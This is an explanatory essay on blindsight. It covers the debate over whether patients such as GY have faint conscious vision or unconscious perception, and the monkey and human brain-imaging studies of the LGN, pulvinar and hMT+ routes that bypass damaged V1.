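Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth showed GY the same bright spots under two instructions. He responded almost nowhere in his blind field except along its edge and near the centre of gaze when told to press a key if he saw something, but across large parts of it when told to press if he was aware of something. Weiskrantz had earlier found the same difference in a patient called EY, who seemed densely blind when asked about seeing but had a "practically full" visual field when asked about awareness.

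GY's reports could also change when the question stayed the same. In one experiment he had to say which of two intervals contained a flashing black disc. When the experimenters told him beforehand where the discs would be, he answered correctly on 98% and 97% of trials at two positions and reported awareness on 65% and 62% of them. He said he was "seeing a lot". Phillips cites this as a case in which GY acknowledged seeing a stimulus he often claimed to be unaware of.

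These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that patients experience nothing, but they don't show what the patients experience. Michel and Lau suggest that someone might learn to notice a side effect of the stimulus, such as a slight pull on the eyes, and so know that something is there without being aware of what it is.

A more informative method is to let patients grade their experience. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, did this with GR, a 31-year-old woman with damage to her left visual cortex. They first flashed letters around the screen and found that she missed everything in the upper right quadrant. They then showed her figures and asked her to identify each one and say whether she had seen it, yes or no. They repeated the test with four answers about her experience: not seen, weak glimpse, almost clear image and clear image. Volunteers with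 normal vision had earlier created these four levels when asked for a scale whose steps they could tell apart.

Brogaard and Gatzia, in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, reprint the counts for the blind quadrant:

| GR's report | Trials | Figure named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: seen | 7 | 6 |
| Yes/no: not seen | 26 | 12 |
| Graded: clear image | 7 | 7 |
| Graded: almost clear image | 11 | 8 |
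| Graded: weak glimpse | 12 | 3 |
| Graded: not seen | 3 | 0 |

GR named 18 of the 33 figures correctly in both versions of the test. With yes/no answers, two-thirds of her correct responses came on trials she called unseen, which looks like blindsight, but with graded answers none did. She said "seen" seven times in the yes/no version and "clear image" seven times in the later graded version, so she may have been using "seen" only for fully clear images.

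The last row is weak evidence because it covers only three trials. If GR could name 46% of unseen figures, as the yes/no version suggests, she would still get all three wrong about one time in six. Including the trials with weak glimpses gives 3 correct out of 15, which is much better evidence that her accuracy depended on how clear her experience was. But she had some experience in most of those 15 trials, so they cannot rule out a little unconscious vision when she had none.

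SL, the patient who did slightly better with moving stripes than with still ones, gave similar results in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*. Her "guesses" when she had two answers to choose from corresponded to both "no experience" and "weak experience" when she had four. When she reported no experience, she did no better than chance. Phillips counts this as support, but Michel and Lau point out that SL was at chance on four of the five tasks while reporting awareness on more than half the trials, so whatever she was aware of didn't usually help her answer. Her results support Phillips's claim that a yes/no question misses weak experiences, but they are poor evidence that those experiences explain accurate performance.

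### Feeling something without being able to detect it

Clémentine Garric and colleagues went further in 2019 and added an answer that didn't mention vision. They tested eight people with half-field blindness. On each trial an X, an O or nothing appeared. In one task patients said whether there had been a stimulus, and in the other whether it was an X or an O, guessing if necessary. After each answer they chose one of five descriptions:

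1. They saw nothing.
2. They probably saw nothing, but were unsure.
3. They had a feeling of something.
4. They saw something.
5. They saw it clearly enough to name it.

Garric and colleagues classed one patient as having type 1 blindsight and three as having no blindsight. They classed the other four as having "blindsense", because the descriptions these patients chose distinguished stimuli from blanks, but the patients could not tell an X from an O. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, a later review, adds that three of these four also performed at chance when saying whether anything had appeared.

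In *Making sense of blindsense*, Phillips (2020) re-examined the response counts. Two of the patients, P6 and P7, had never said "yes" to a blank in the detection task, but P6 had reported only one stimulus and P7 none. Since z(0) is minus infinity, the formula for d′ gives P6 infinite sensitivity and has no meaningful value for P7. Researchers usually replace the zeros with small numbers to avoid this problem, but with so few "yes" answers the result depends heavily on the numbers they choose.

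P6 and P7 may have been unable to detect the letters, or they may have been extremely cautious. Their graded answers favour caution, because they differed between letters and blanks. On this explanation, P6 and P7 had a usable signal and were willing to say "I felt something", but not "yes". Phillips doesn't offer this explanation for the third patient at chance on detection.

He also argues that the five descriptions do not form a scale. Someone may feel something but be certain they saw nothing, and so agree with the third description and reject the second. This matters for P2, the patient with supposed type 1 blindsight. She chose the second or third description on more than half of the trials with a letter, which is not a complete absence of awareness. She chose the second on 40% of the trials she got right and only 17% of those she got wrong.

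Patient P1 did significantly worse than chance at telling X from O, so he must have had some information about the letters. Phillips suggests that the two letters looked different from each other to P1, but not like letters in his sighted field, and that he matched the two appearances to the wrong names. Telling P1 that his answers were wrong would test this, because he should quickly reverse them if Phillips is right.

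Derrien, Garric and colleagues defend blindsense by arguing that patients in clinics very often describe feeling things they cannot see, and that earlier questionnaires had no option for reporting this. That is a good reason to add the option, but it doesn't yet give us good reason to think that these patients can't detect what they feel, because the detection task was a yes/no test. A two-interval test would be much less affected by patients' reluctance to say yes when they are unsure.

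### Pupils, blinks and small eye movements

An obvious way to avoid relying on patients' reports is to find another sign of awareness. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* tested changes in pupil size, blinks, and microsaccades, which are tiny movements the eyes make while a person tries to keep them still. The experimenters showed shapes for three seconds in the sighted and blind fields of eight patients. The patients had to press a key for red shapes, but the main analysis used the white and grey shapes, which required no response.

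Four patients reported awareness on more than 10% of trials in the blind field, and the other four on fewer. In the "aware" group, the eyes responded to shapes in the blind field much as they did to those in the sighted field, but more weakly and briefly. The "unaware" group showed no response on average. A computer program used the eye recordings to distinguish shapes from blanks, and was right 67% of the time for the sighted field. For the blind field, it was more accurate with the aware group than with the unaware group, but not significantly better than chance with either.

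One man, P4, at first reported none of the red shapes in his blind quadrant. His eyes had responded to the shapes, so the experimenters interviewed him. P4 said he sometimes had a sense of movement, vibration or static there, but thought it came and went at random. They then told him to press the key whenever he had such a sensation, whether or not he thought a shape had caused it. After that, he responded to 54% of the shapes and never to a blank. When asked which way up the shape was, he got 34 of 54 right, a score that someone guessing would equal or beat about 4% of the time.

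P4 had been discarding a reliable signal because he did not know it was one. He would have been classed as completely blind in that quadrant on the first test, and perhaps as having type 1 blindsight on a forced-choice test. His case is probably the clearest evidence that a patient's denial can reflect a judgement about what counts as a relevant answer. But he described these sensations as "no vision", so his case does not establish that he had faint sight.

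The eye measures are not a detector of consciousness either. P5, a woman in the unaware group, blinked less and made fewer microsaccades when shapes appeared in her blind field, much as she did on her sighted side, yet she almost never reported anything in the blind field. Either she was aware and did not say so, or the eyes can respond without awareness. We could choose between these explanations only if we already knew whether the eye responses indicate awareness.

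### Equal scores with unequal awareness

Michel and Lau accept that patients are often aware of something, but claim that in some cases awareness falls much further than sensitivity. They rely most on an experiment in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli in GY's sighted field until he could tell them apart only as well as those in his blind field. GY reported awareness on 43% of trials in the sighted field and 3% in the blind field.

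Phillips replies that two people can get the same score through different kinds of vision. A colour-blind driver can use a traffic light's position to tell whether it means stop, while someone who can't recognise shapes can use its colour. GY's experience on the blind side may lack colour, shape and ordinary brightness, so he may demand a stronger signal before calling it awareness.

A stricter criterion for reporting awareness could explain a difference of this size. If the signals vary equally on both sides, a drop in reports of awareness from 43% to 3% requires a criterion about 1.7 standard deviations higher. That is close to the strictness that Azzopardi and Cowey measured in GY's yes/no answers.

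Michel and Lau think it unlikely that GY would use two such different criteria in one experiment, because people with normal vision are poor at using separate criteria for different places. But those people have the same kind of experience in both places, so their difficulty is an imperfect guide to GY's. GY's reports also change within the blind field when experimenters alter the contrast, speed or position of a stimulus, in ways that don't match the changes in his accuracy. To Michel and Lau, it seems ad hoc to explain all this by strange experiences that he fails to acknowledge, unless Phillips can show that the experiences have some other effect.

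Phillips suggests that GY might also have picked up what researchers expected of him. GY has taken part in experiments since early adulthood, reads the papers about himself and has appeared in documentaries, and his scientific importance depends on his being unaware of what is shown on his blind side. Michel and Lau answer that such expectations should also have affected the bets he placed on his answers in the same experiment, but he bet high as often on the blind side as on the sighted side.

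These bets are part of the evidence against Phillips. GY's high bets picked out his correct answers less well on the blind side, which suggests that he knew he was doing well overall but not which guesses were good. Phillips had objected that betting results may reflect a reluctance to lose money. Michel and Lau's observation that GY bet equally often on both sides answers this objection, but not another of his, that the signal may fade or pick up noise between the answer and the bet. GY's bets on the blind side also seem to have been better than random, which is surprising if he had no awareness of what he was judging.

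Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the quadrant, upper or lower, in which a striped patch had *not* appeared. For high-contrast patches in his blind field, he wrongly named the patch's actual location on 62% of trials, almost as often as when they asked him to name it (64%). They argued that he would have named the other quadrant if he had been conscious of the patch's location.

But Phillips suggests that GY might have picked the quadrant with the stronger signal as usual, intending to switch only if he saw the patch. With such a strict criterion for having seen it, he would hardly ever have switched. This explanation seems at least as good as Persaud and Cowey's. If an unconscious signal can guide a slow, deliberate choice of one quadrant, it is unclear why it could not guide a choice of the other.

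### Aware of the right thing?

A more serious difficulty for Phillips is that awareness of *something* doesn't explain how a patient knows what it is. If GY senses only that an event has occurred, he can't use that sensation to judge whether a line was vertical or horizontal. Michel and Lau therefore argue that Phillips needs patients to be conscious of the particular features they use. They cite Weiskrantz's observation that DB sometimes did better under conditions in which he no longer acknowledged any experience.

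Phillips has an answer for moving stimuli, because Stoerig and Barth showed GY a blurred, low-contrast moving texture on his sighted side that he accepted as a match for his experience of a moving bar on his blind side. He judged the direction and orientation of the two about equally well. They found no such match for stationary stimuli. As soon as GY could see anything on the sighted side, he called it "visual" and unlike what he was aware of on the blind side. The case for conscious vision is therefore much stronger for moving stimuli, and the case for a loss of awareness rests largely on stationary or slow ones.

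Brogaard and Gatzia make a similar distinction about colour. GY could name a blurred patch as red or green when it appeared suddenly, but not when the experimenters uncovered it slowly or when it was already there as he opened his eyes. He said that each colour gave him a different feeling when it appeared suddenly. Brogaard and Gatzia conclude that he was conscious of the feeling and used it as a clue to the colour, which he did not consciously perceive. They call his awareness of the feeling non-perceptual.

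They compare GY to a spectator at a football match who works out that some fans are Swedish from their blue and yellow face paint. If the spectator learns that half of the Danes have also painted their faces blue and yellow, the fans stop seeming Swedish, though the paint looks the same. A real colour experience, like a visual illusion, would persist after the person learned that it was misleading.

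This describes GY's reports well, and Phillips could accept most of it. He too thinks that patients may sense only how much something stands out from its surroundings. The two sides disagree about whether to call the feeling a form of vision, and whether GY unconsciously perceives a colour that he infers from it. There is some reason to doubt that he perceives the colour at all. Phillips notes that GY could not tell blue from yellow when the yellow was much brighter, as one would expect if he were comparing the strength of two events.

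Brogaard and Gatzia's other argument is less convincing. They say that caution can't account for blindsight, because two-interval tests remove the effect of the criterion. The tests do remove it from patients' correct guesses, but Phillips doesn't dispute those. He attributes patients' denials of seeing to caution, and two-interval tests don't remove the effect of caution from their answers to questions about what they see.

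### Two kinds of criterion

Michel and Lau have a further reply, which would apply even if a criterion explained every result. They propose that, besides the rule a person follows when answering, the brain may have a perceptual criterion, a level of activity below which a signal produces no experience. Neurons that respond to elephants presumably fire occasionally when no elephant is present, yet people do not have faint experiences of elephants all day. If damage leaves signals from the blind field below the perceptual criterion, patients answer strictly, saying "no", because they experience nothing.

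The proposal has some independent support. In one experiment on mice, researchers used light to change the activity of neurons in V1 on randomly chosen presentations. This changed how readily the mice responded but had little effect on their sensitivity. Michel and Lau argue that the change must have happened in perception, because the mice could not have revised their decision rule so quickly. But a mouse's readiness to respond is not a report of experience, and the mice had an intact V1.

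Phillips considered a perceptual criterion in his original paper and gave two reasons for not using it. First, his account needs only one conscious signal and one rule for answering, whereas a perceptual criterion adds another kind of process. Second, patients change their reports when experimenters reword the question or offer more answers, and he thinks it is much more plausible that these changes affect what people say than what they see.

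The appeal to simplicity is not very strong, as Phillips accepts that it would fail if there were good independent grounds for a perceptual criterion. The effect of wording is better evidence. P4 went from reporting nothing to reporting half of the shapes after a conversation, which is very unlikely to have repaired his vision. But this shows only that *some* denials come from the rule for answering. GY's 43% and 3% came from one experiment in which he answered the same question about both sides.

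Michel and Lau end by asking what evidence could persuade someone who treats every criterion effect as response bias. If equal sensitivity always means equal awareness, no experiment could find a loss of awareness without a loss of sensitivity. Conversely, if any denial can count as a sign of a raised perceptual criterion, no experiment could show that a person who denied seeing something was only being cautious. Measures of d′ and criterion can't distinguish a raised perceptual criterion from cautious responding, because both produce the same pattern of answers.

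### Awareness and the need for V1

Whether a task requires V1 is a separate question from whether the patient is aware of doing it. GY can judge the direction of a moving bar in a region of his visual field after losing the part of V1 that served it, and his score and the damage to V1 are the same whether or not the judgement is conscious. If Phillips is right, a strange conscious experience helps GY make the judgement, and some conscious vision is possible without that part of V1. If the judgement is unconscious, V1 may matter for awareness in a way that it doesn't for judging direction.

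What V1 seems to be needed for depends heavily on whether the test is yes/no or forced-choice. A researcher who only asked GY whether he saw a stationary pattern would probably conclude that detecting it requires V1, while one who asked him which of two intervals contained it would conclude that it doesn't.

Everyday life is more like the yes/no test, because people have to decide whether anything is there before they act on it. Nobody tells them that an object is about to appear in one of two places. The psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Phillips doubts that patients could recognise a glass there, but he also points out that nobody reaches for a glass unless they think there is one. GY recalled that as a boy he "literally used to walk into lamp-posts". A signal that a patient habitually disregards is of little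 use outside the laboratory, whether or not it comes with a faint experience.

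## Lesions and blocked pathways in monkeys

Nobody tested DB, GY or TN before they lost V1, so nobody knows how well they could use the routes around it beforehand. Experimenters also can't switch off a patient's superior colliculus to see whether the good guesses stop. In monkeys, they can give the same test before and after V1 is removed, and later use a drug to briefly silence a small part of the brain. A surgeon can remove V1 on only one side, leaving the other as a comparison, and check the extent of the damage with a scan.

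### Helen and monkey S

Helen took seven years to progress from apparent blindness to running around an arena, but she showed the first signs of sight much sooner. Humphrey recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that she was taking pieces of apple from his hand within a few hours of his starting to play with her.

Humphrey (1974), in *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex*, concluded that Helen had permanently lost "focal vision", roughly the kind used to examine and recognise things. He thought she had kept the capacity for "ambient vision", the kind used to get around, but had not expressed it at first. Her behaviour in the first few hours is good evidence for this, because new long-distance connections could not have grown that quickly. Signals from her eyes must already have been reaching parts of the brain that could guide her arm. But a year had passed since the operation, so the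 rest of her brain had had plenty of time to change.

Helen's skill also failed when she was upset or frightened, and she stumbled about as if she were in the dark again. Even if such vision works well for finding peanuts, it would be of little help in escaping from a predator.

A monkey can also lose much of V1 without anyone noticing. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey* describes S, a seven-year-old macaque with extensive V1 damage that was not caused by surgery. She behaved much like her cage mates and learned to enter a transport box about as quickly as other monkeys, but she struggled with a touchscreen task that evidently demanded more of V1. Her trainers first rewarded her for touching the screen anywhere while it showed coloured characters, which she learned to do within a week. She then had to touch a single character wherever it appeared. After six weeks she still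 needed between 30 and 91 minutes for 40 to 50 trials, and she never got beyond the early stages of training.

### Targets that monkeys class as blanks

Monkeys can't say that they saw nothing, so in 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig gave them another way to report it. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes their two tasks. In the first, a monkey with V1 damage on one side pressed a square in the middle of a touchscreen. A light then flashed in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward for touching that corner. The monkeys were right more than 90% of the time, even on the blind side.

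In the second task, the monkeys had to touch a large white square on their sighted side when there was no flash. They also touched the square when a flash appeared on their blind side, although touching the flash would have earned them a reward. Cowey and Stoerig concluded that the monkeys, like human patients, were not aware of flashes they could locate.

The philosophers Mole and Kelly objected in 2006 that the monkeys might have consciously seen the flashes in the first task and overlooked them in the second. The second task had a more complicated rule to remember, and they argued that a greater demand on memory narrows attention, so a monkey with a damaged visual cortex might miss things at the edge of the scene.

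Allen-Hermanson accepts that the comparison is flawed but doubts that attention explains the result. People with one disorder of attention, usually after damage to the parietal lobe, can recognise a single object but can't point to it. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys had almost the opposite problem. They could touch a flash on the blind side but did not recognise fruit or model snakes there, even though snakes should be especially likely to get a monkey's attention.

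Allen-Hermanson proposes a single task to settle the matter. The monkey would touch a green area if it saw a letter and a red area if it didn't, and each area would have separate parts for X and O. A monkey that lost V1 after learning this might touch the X in the red area when shown an X on its blind side, and so identify the letter while classing the trial as blank. But the monkey would never have had a reason to learn the difference between the two red parts. Phillips could also reply that a cautious monkey with a faint experience of the letter would do the same.

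Caution may explain the original result too, because the white square turned the second task into something like a yes/no test. But a strict criterion alone can't explain why Yoshida and Isa's two macaques had a higher d′ in the blind field on forced-choice tests than on yes/no tests. The monkeys showed no such gap for barely visible stimuli on the sighted side, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. A criterion that drifts from trial to trial only for the blind field could still produce it, as it could for GY.

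*Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* (2021) provides less direct evidence of how monkeys interpret signals from the blind field. The monkeys moved their eyes around a screen to find a hidden area, and a visual cue appeared when they found it. Cues in the blind field helped them learn where the area was, but they kept searching after those cues, whereas they stopped when the cue appeared on the sighted side. The monkeys could therefore learn where to look from a cue in the blind field without taking it as a sign that they had found the area.

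### Silencing the LGN

None of these tests identifies the route the signals take. Schmid, Mrowka and colleagues (2010), in *Blindsight depends on the lateral geniculate nucleus*, investigated this in two macaques with long-standing damage to part of V1 on one side. The damage left each monkey blind in a region about 2 to 7 degrees from the point it was looking at.

The monkeys earned a reward for looking at a small spot when one appeared, and for keeping their eyes still on the third of trials when none did. In the blind region, they found about half of the spots with the highest contrast, and kept looking straight ahead when the spots were faint. They never detected bright spots that fell on the natural blind spot of the eye, so scattered light does not explain their success. In brain scans, a rotating chequered pattern in the blind region still activated visual areas beyond V1, at about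 20% of the normal level.

Schmid and colleagues then injected the LGN with a drug that imitates the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. They mixed in a substance visible on scans, which indicated that the injection had spread about 3 mm. The monkeys stopped detecting spots in the blind region, but did as well as before on the sighted side. Activity beyond V1 fell to less than 5% of normal.

This is strong evidence that these monkeys needed the LGN, but it does not show how the signals reached it. Schmid and colleagues suspect that the signals pass through the koniocellular cells, which lie between the main layers of the LGN and can survive the loss of V1. Some of these cells send fibres directly to the motion area MT. They also receive fibres from the superior colliculus, so a signal could travel from the retina through the colliculus and the LGN to the cortex. Silencing the LGN would block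 that route as well as the direct one from the retina.

### Blocking the route through the pulvinar

Schmid and colleagues took their result as evidence against the older idea that the signals pass from the colliculus to the pulvinar. In *Dissecting the circuit for blindsight*, Masaharu Kinoshita and colleagues tested that idea directly. They removed nearly all of V1 on one side in one macaque, and most of it in another. They began their experiments on the pulvinar 33 months after the operation in the first monkey and 98 months after in the second.

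On each trial, the point the monkey was looking at disappeared just as a spot appeared elsewhere, and the monkey got juice for looking straight at the spot. Both monkeys had recovered to about 90% correct with bright spots. A drug injected into the lower outer part of the pulvinar, where cells respond to signals from the colliculus, made them miss many more spots in the blind field and respond more slowly. Injections of salt water had no such effect. The drug made no difference at one position in the second monkey's visual field, which probably corresponded to a surviving piece of V1.

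The drug may have leaked from the pulvinar into the nearby LGN. Kinoshita and colleagues therefore used two viruses to block only the cells that connect the colliculus to the pulvinar. They injected the first virus into the pulvinar, where it entered nerve endings and travelled back to the cell bodies. It carried a gene for part of the tetanus toxin, which stops a cell from passing on its signals. The second virus, injected into the colliculus, carried a protein that switches the gene on in the presence of doxycycline, an antibiotic. Only cells running from the colliculus to the pulvinar should have received both viruses.

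About ten days after the monkeys started taking doxycycline, their eye movements towards some positions in the blind field became less accurate and slower to begin. Kinoshita and colleagues call the effect moderate and attribute this partly to the limits of the method. The experiment still makes a leak into the LGN a poor explanation, but it doesn't entirely rule out a role for the LGN, because the toxin presumably silences every branch of an affected cell, including any that end there.

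### Whether the results conflict

Kinoshita and colleagues think the two groups disagree mainly because they studied different injuries. Schmid and colleagues removed only grey matter, and only from part of V1, so most of the LGN probably survived. Kinoshita's team made much larger lesions that included the white matter underneath. When they later counted koniocellular cells in the LGN on the damaged side, they found 34% of the number on the intact side in one monkey and 18% in the other. A brain that has lost most of these cells may have to rely more on the pulvinar.

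They also point out that Schmid and colleagues mainly used moving patterns for their scans. The moving patterns can't explain the difference in behaviour, because both groups tested whether monkeys would look at a small spot. A more relevant difference may be that Schmid's monkeys had to decide whether there was a spot at all, whereas Kinoshita's monkeys had a spot to find on every trial.

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A monkey may need both the LGN and the pulvinar. Each might carry a signal too weak to guide the eyes without the other, in which case blocking either would ruin the monkey's performance. Schmid and colleagues did not silence the pulvinar, but argued against its role from anatomy and earlier recordings. Kinoshita and colleagues did not silence the LGN. The obvious next experiment, which they recommend, is to silence each in the same animal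 and compare the effects on several tasks. Evidence from patients has not settled the question either, although Ajina and Bridge (2018), in *Blindsight relies on a functional connection*, favour the LGN.

### How quickly vision returns

The monkeys in these experiments had months or years to adapt before researchers silenced the LGN or pulvinar. Yoshida and Isa's two monkeys scored over 95% on both the forced-choice and yes/no tests before surgery. Just after surgery, their accuracy in looking at the correct one of two possible positions fell almost to chance. It recovered to more than 90% and levelled off after about eight weeks.

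Sepe and colleagues studied the early period more closely. They tested two macaques before removing part of V1 on one side, and again three to four weeks afterwards, with targets at 81 positions up to 35 degrees from the centre of gaze. In one task, the central point stayed on and the target appeared without warning. In the other, the central point disappeared as the target appeared, and its disappearance was the monkey's cue to move its eyes.

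The warning made the monkeys move their eyes much more often, but rarely to the right place. These are the median results for positions in the blind field where neither monkey had made a correct movement without the warning:

| Response | First monkey, no warning | First monkey, warning | Second monkey, no warning | Second monkey, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong direction | 10.0% | 47.7% | 7.7% | 45.5% |
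| No movement | 88.6% | 38.3% | 90.9% | 50.9% |

Before surgery, the monkeys had been correct on almost every trial at the same positions. Afterwards, they also made more eye movements when there was no target, often towards the edge of the blind region. Every trial with a warning contained a target, so it is unclear how many of the extra movements were responses to the target and how many to the central point disappearing.

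Some eye movements started in the right direction but arrived late. These were the best sign of early guidance, but in one monkey they were concentrated along the upper edge of the blind region, where some ordinary sight may have survived. Sepe and colleagues favour a "hybrid" account, in which existing routes supply weak signals early on and accurate eye movements depend on changes over the following weeks or months. Their data support the later changes better than the early signals.

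Practice probably matters as well as time. Sepe and colleagues cite research in which many people with a recent stroke in the visual cortex could still judge motion in regions that were blind on a standard eye test. Patients with older injuries and no training mostly couldn't. Training also worked faster when it began early. However, patients' gains may depend on surviving parts of V1, so they may not predict recovery in monkeys that have lost all of it. To separate the effects of practice and time, experimenters would need to leave some monkeys untrained for as long as the others are trained.

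### What recovery says about the brain before the injury

The recovery of eye movements after V1 damage shows that the remaining brain can become good enough at the task, which is a much weaker claim than saying it already duplicated V1's work before the damage.

Several findings suggest that the brain changes how it does the task after V1 is lost. *Dissecting the circuit for blindsight* cites work by David Bender, who thought that pulvinar cells normally driven by V1 might come under the control of the colliculus more than three weeks after the loss. It also cites evidence that monkeys with V1 intact start their eye movements normally after pulvinar damage. If so, the pulvinar became important for this task only after V1 was lost. *The posterior parietal cortex contributes to visuomotor processing for saccades* (2021) reports that silencing parietal cortex on either side of the brain disrupted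 recovered eye movements to the blind field, unlike in intact animals.

Scans of other visual areas are harder to interpret. In *Visually Driven Activation in Macaque Areas V2 and V3*, Schmid, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2009) scanned V2 and V3, which lie next to V1, from 1 to 22 months after a V1 lesion. Responses there were about 70% weaker than before surgery and did not change systematically during that period. If this is typical, monkeys may improve after the first month by making better use of a signal that stays much the same. Yet when other researchers temporarily cooled V1, more than 95% of the neurons in V2 and V3 stopped firing. Either the responses had partly recovered within a month of the lesion, or the scans picked up incoming signals too weak to make the neurons fire.

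Age at injury also matters. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* compares monkeys that lost a whole hemisphere in infancy with monkeys that lost one as adults. Only those operated on in infancy could detect things far into the blind side. The operation removes far more than V1, but the result suggests that some routes around the damage have to develop rather than already being in place.

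A side route would be an idle duplicate of V1 only if previously intact animals kept performing well as soon as V1 stopped working, and if silencing the route while V1 was working did not change their behaviour. The colliculus appears to fail the second condition, because silencing it in intact monkeys delays their eye movements. The near-chance scores just after V1 surgery are weaker evidence that no side route immediately replaces V1, because a monkey that has just had brain surgery may be unable to use signals that are still there. A fairer test would be to cool V1 in a trained monkey and give the monkey forced choices before its brain could adapt.

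## Brain scans and lesion maps in patients

In people, the evidence about these routes comes from strokes and injuries, which damage different parts of the brain in different patients. Researchers can compare patients who have residual vision with patients who don't, and look for structures that survive only in the first group. Sara Ajina, Holly Bridge and their colleagues at Oxford have done much of this work.

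### The connection between the LGN and hMT+

Ajina, Pestilli and colleagues (2015), in *Human blindsight is mediated by an intact geniculo-extrastriate pathway*, studied 17 people who had acquired V1 damage on one side as adults. Twelve could tell which of two intervals contained a high-contrast pattern in the blind field, and five couldn't. The team scanned them with diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through brain tissue. Water moves more easily along a bundle of nerve fibres than across it, so a computer can trace the bundle's likely path from one area to another.

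The table gives the number of patients in whom the computer found each path. The first two paths are on the damaged side of the brain, and the third joins the two sides.

| Path | With blindsight | Without blindsight |
|---|---|---|
| LGN to hMT+ | 12 of 12 | 4 of 5 |
| Superior colliculus to hMT+ | 8 of 12 | 3 of 5 |
| hMT+ to hMT+ on the other side | 6 of 12 | 1 of 5 |

The four LGN paths in people without blindsight ran through badly damaged tissue. Fractional anisotropy, a measure from 0 to 1 that usually falls when fibres are damaged, averaged 0.29 in the part of the path nearer hMT+, compared with 0.44 on the intact side of the brain. In people with blindsight, the figures were 0.39 and 0.42. Ajina and colleagues concluded that an intact connection between the LGN and hMT+ may be necessary and sufficient for blindsight.

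The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The patients without blindsight had much larger lesions, averaging 37 cubic centimetres compared with 13 in those with blindsight, and patients with larger lesions tended to have worse damage to the LGN path. A large stroke could therefore have destroyed both the path and something else that blindsight needs. Across all the patients, the condition of the path was only weakly related to the test score (r = 0.44, p = 0.09).

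The case against the colliculus depends partly on how strictly the computer discards stray paths. With a looser rule, it found a path from the colliculus in all 12 people with blindsight, though some of these paths had fewer than five traced lines and looked implausible. The scans also couldn't separate fibres leaving the LGN from fibres leaving the pulvinar, which is very close to it. They are good evidence that some route runs from the thalamus to hMT+, but not that it starts in the LGN rather than the pulvinar.

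The scans count against the idea that blindsight always comes from surviving islands of V1. At least three people with blindsight had lost either all of V1 on one side or the white matter beneath it, while two people without blindsight still had small pieces of V1.

Ajina and Bridge (2018), in *Blindsight relies on a functional connection*, used a different measure that could distinguish the LGN from the pulvinar. They removed the responses to the stimuli from the scans and correlated the remaining activity between areas, because areas that communicate tend to become more and less active together. Of the 14 patients they tested, eight could detect moving dots in the blind field. On the damaged side, the average correlation between the LGN and hMT+ was 0.25 in those eight and −0.03 in the other six. The correlations of hMT+ with the pulvinar and with the colliculus didn't differ significantly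 between the groups.

Lesion size is a less likely explanation this time, because it had no clear relation to the strength of the link between the LGN and hMT+. But a correlation doesn't show which area drives the other, and hMT+ might receive its signals from elsewhere and send some back to the LGN. Ajina and Bridge think this unlikely, because the LGN was the only deep structure they tested whose link with hMT+ was missing in patients without blindsight.

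The patients without blindsight still have a link between hMT+ and the colliculus or pulvinar, so that link isn't enough for detecting these dots. Blindsight may still require one or both of those structures. The colliculus also sends signals to the LGN, and monkeys that have recovered some vision after losing V1 can lose it again when experimenters silence the colliculus.

Even with the link, patients often extracted very little from the dots. Only four of the eight could tell horizontal from vertical motion.

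### A tract on the undamaged side

Sungkarat, Chaeyklinthes and colleagues (2024) examined the same connection in *Preserved motion perception and the density of cortical projections to V5*. They tested 20 patients and 28 people with normal vision, using ordinary perimetry with still lights and a second test with moving dots. They measured preserved motion vision as the difference between the two scores. They also traced connections between seven brain areas, covering 42 combinations of starting point and destination.

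Only two of the 42 correlated significantly with preserved motion vision: the LGN–hMT+ connection on the *undamaged* side of the brain, traced in each direction (correlations of 0.60 and 0.56). On the damaged side, where the Oxford group had found the crucial difference, the correlations were close to zero.

The two studies measured different things. Sungkarat and colleagues told people to respond when they perceived movement and did not encourage them to guess, so their test measures conscious motion vision rather than blindsight. Many of their patients had damage to the fibres leading to V1 rather than to V1 itself, and some could faintly see stationary lights.

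The correlation is also hard to interpret. The published p-values fit a sample of about 42 people, so the calculation must have included many with normal vision. These people scored close to zero for "preserved" motion vision because they saw still lights as well as moving ones. The patients had higher scores on average, and also denser connections on the undamaged side. Pooling two groups that differ on both measures can produce a correlation even if neither group has one. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the undamaged hemisphere detects motion on the blind side, though people who have lost a whole hemisphere provide better evidence that it can.

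### The lesion map

Willis and colleagues outlined the lesions of 39 patients on scans and compared each lesion's position with the patient's scores. All 39 patients tried to detect striped patches, 24 also tried to detect moving dots, and 19 tried to detect pictures of faces and places. In all three tests, they only had to say which of two intervals contained the stimulus.

The extent of V1 damage had no relation to any of the scores. This doesn't mean that V1 is unimportant for vision, because the experimenters always put the stimulus where the patient was already blind. The part of V1 serving that place had already lost its function or its input, and damage to the rest of V1 would mainly affect vision elsewhere.

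Damage to hMT+ mattered much more. None of the eight patients with any damage there showed residual vision for moving dots, or for faces and places. Six of them were also at chance with the stripes, and the other two had lost only 2% and 20% of hMT+.

hMT+ is a motion area, so it is odd that losing it should stop people from detecting still pictures. Patients may detect the pictures by their sudden appearance, which might be enough to activate hMT+. Damage to other tissue may also be responsible, since a lesion large enough to reach hMT+ from V1 usually destroys a lot of tissue in between. Damage to the occipital lobe as a whole was related to all three scores, and nobody who had lost more than 20% of it on the affected side could detect the dots or pictures.

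An intact hMT+ wasn't enough either, since seven patients had one and still performed at chance. To find out what else these patients might have lost, Willis and colleagues divided the brain into tiny cubes and tested whether damage to each one was associated with worse detection of the stripes. They flipped the left-sided lesions so that all the damage was on the same side, controlled for total lesion size, and excluded cubes damaged in fewer than three patients.

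The critical region was in the white matter near hMT+, in the bundle of fibres that carries signals from the LGN to the visual cortex. It overlapped with the LGN–hMT+ path that the Oxford group had traced in healthy hemispheres, but was not centred on it. Three other large fibre tracts also run through the region. The map therefore fits the earlier findings but doesn't show that the LGN–hMT+ path is the one that matters. It also isn't fully independent confirmation, because some of the patients had taken part in the earlier Oxford research.

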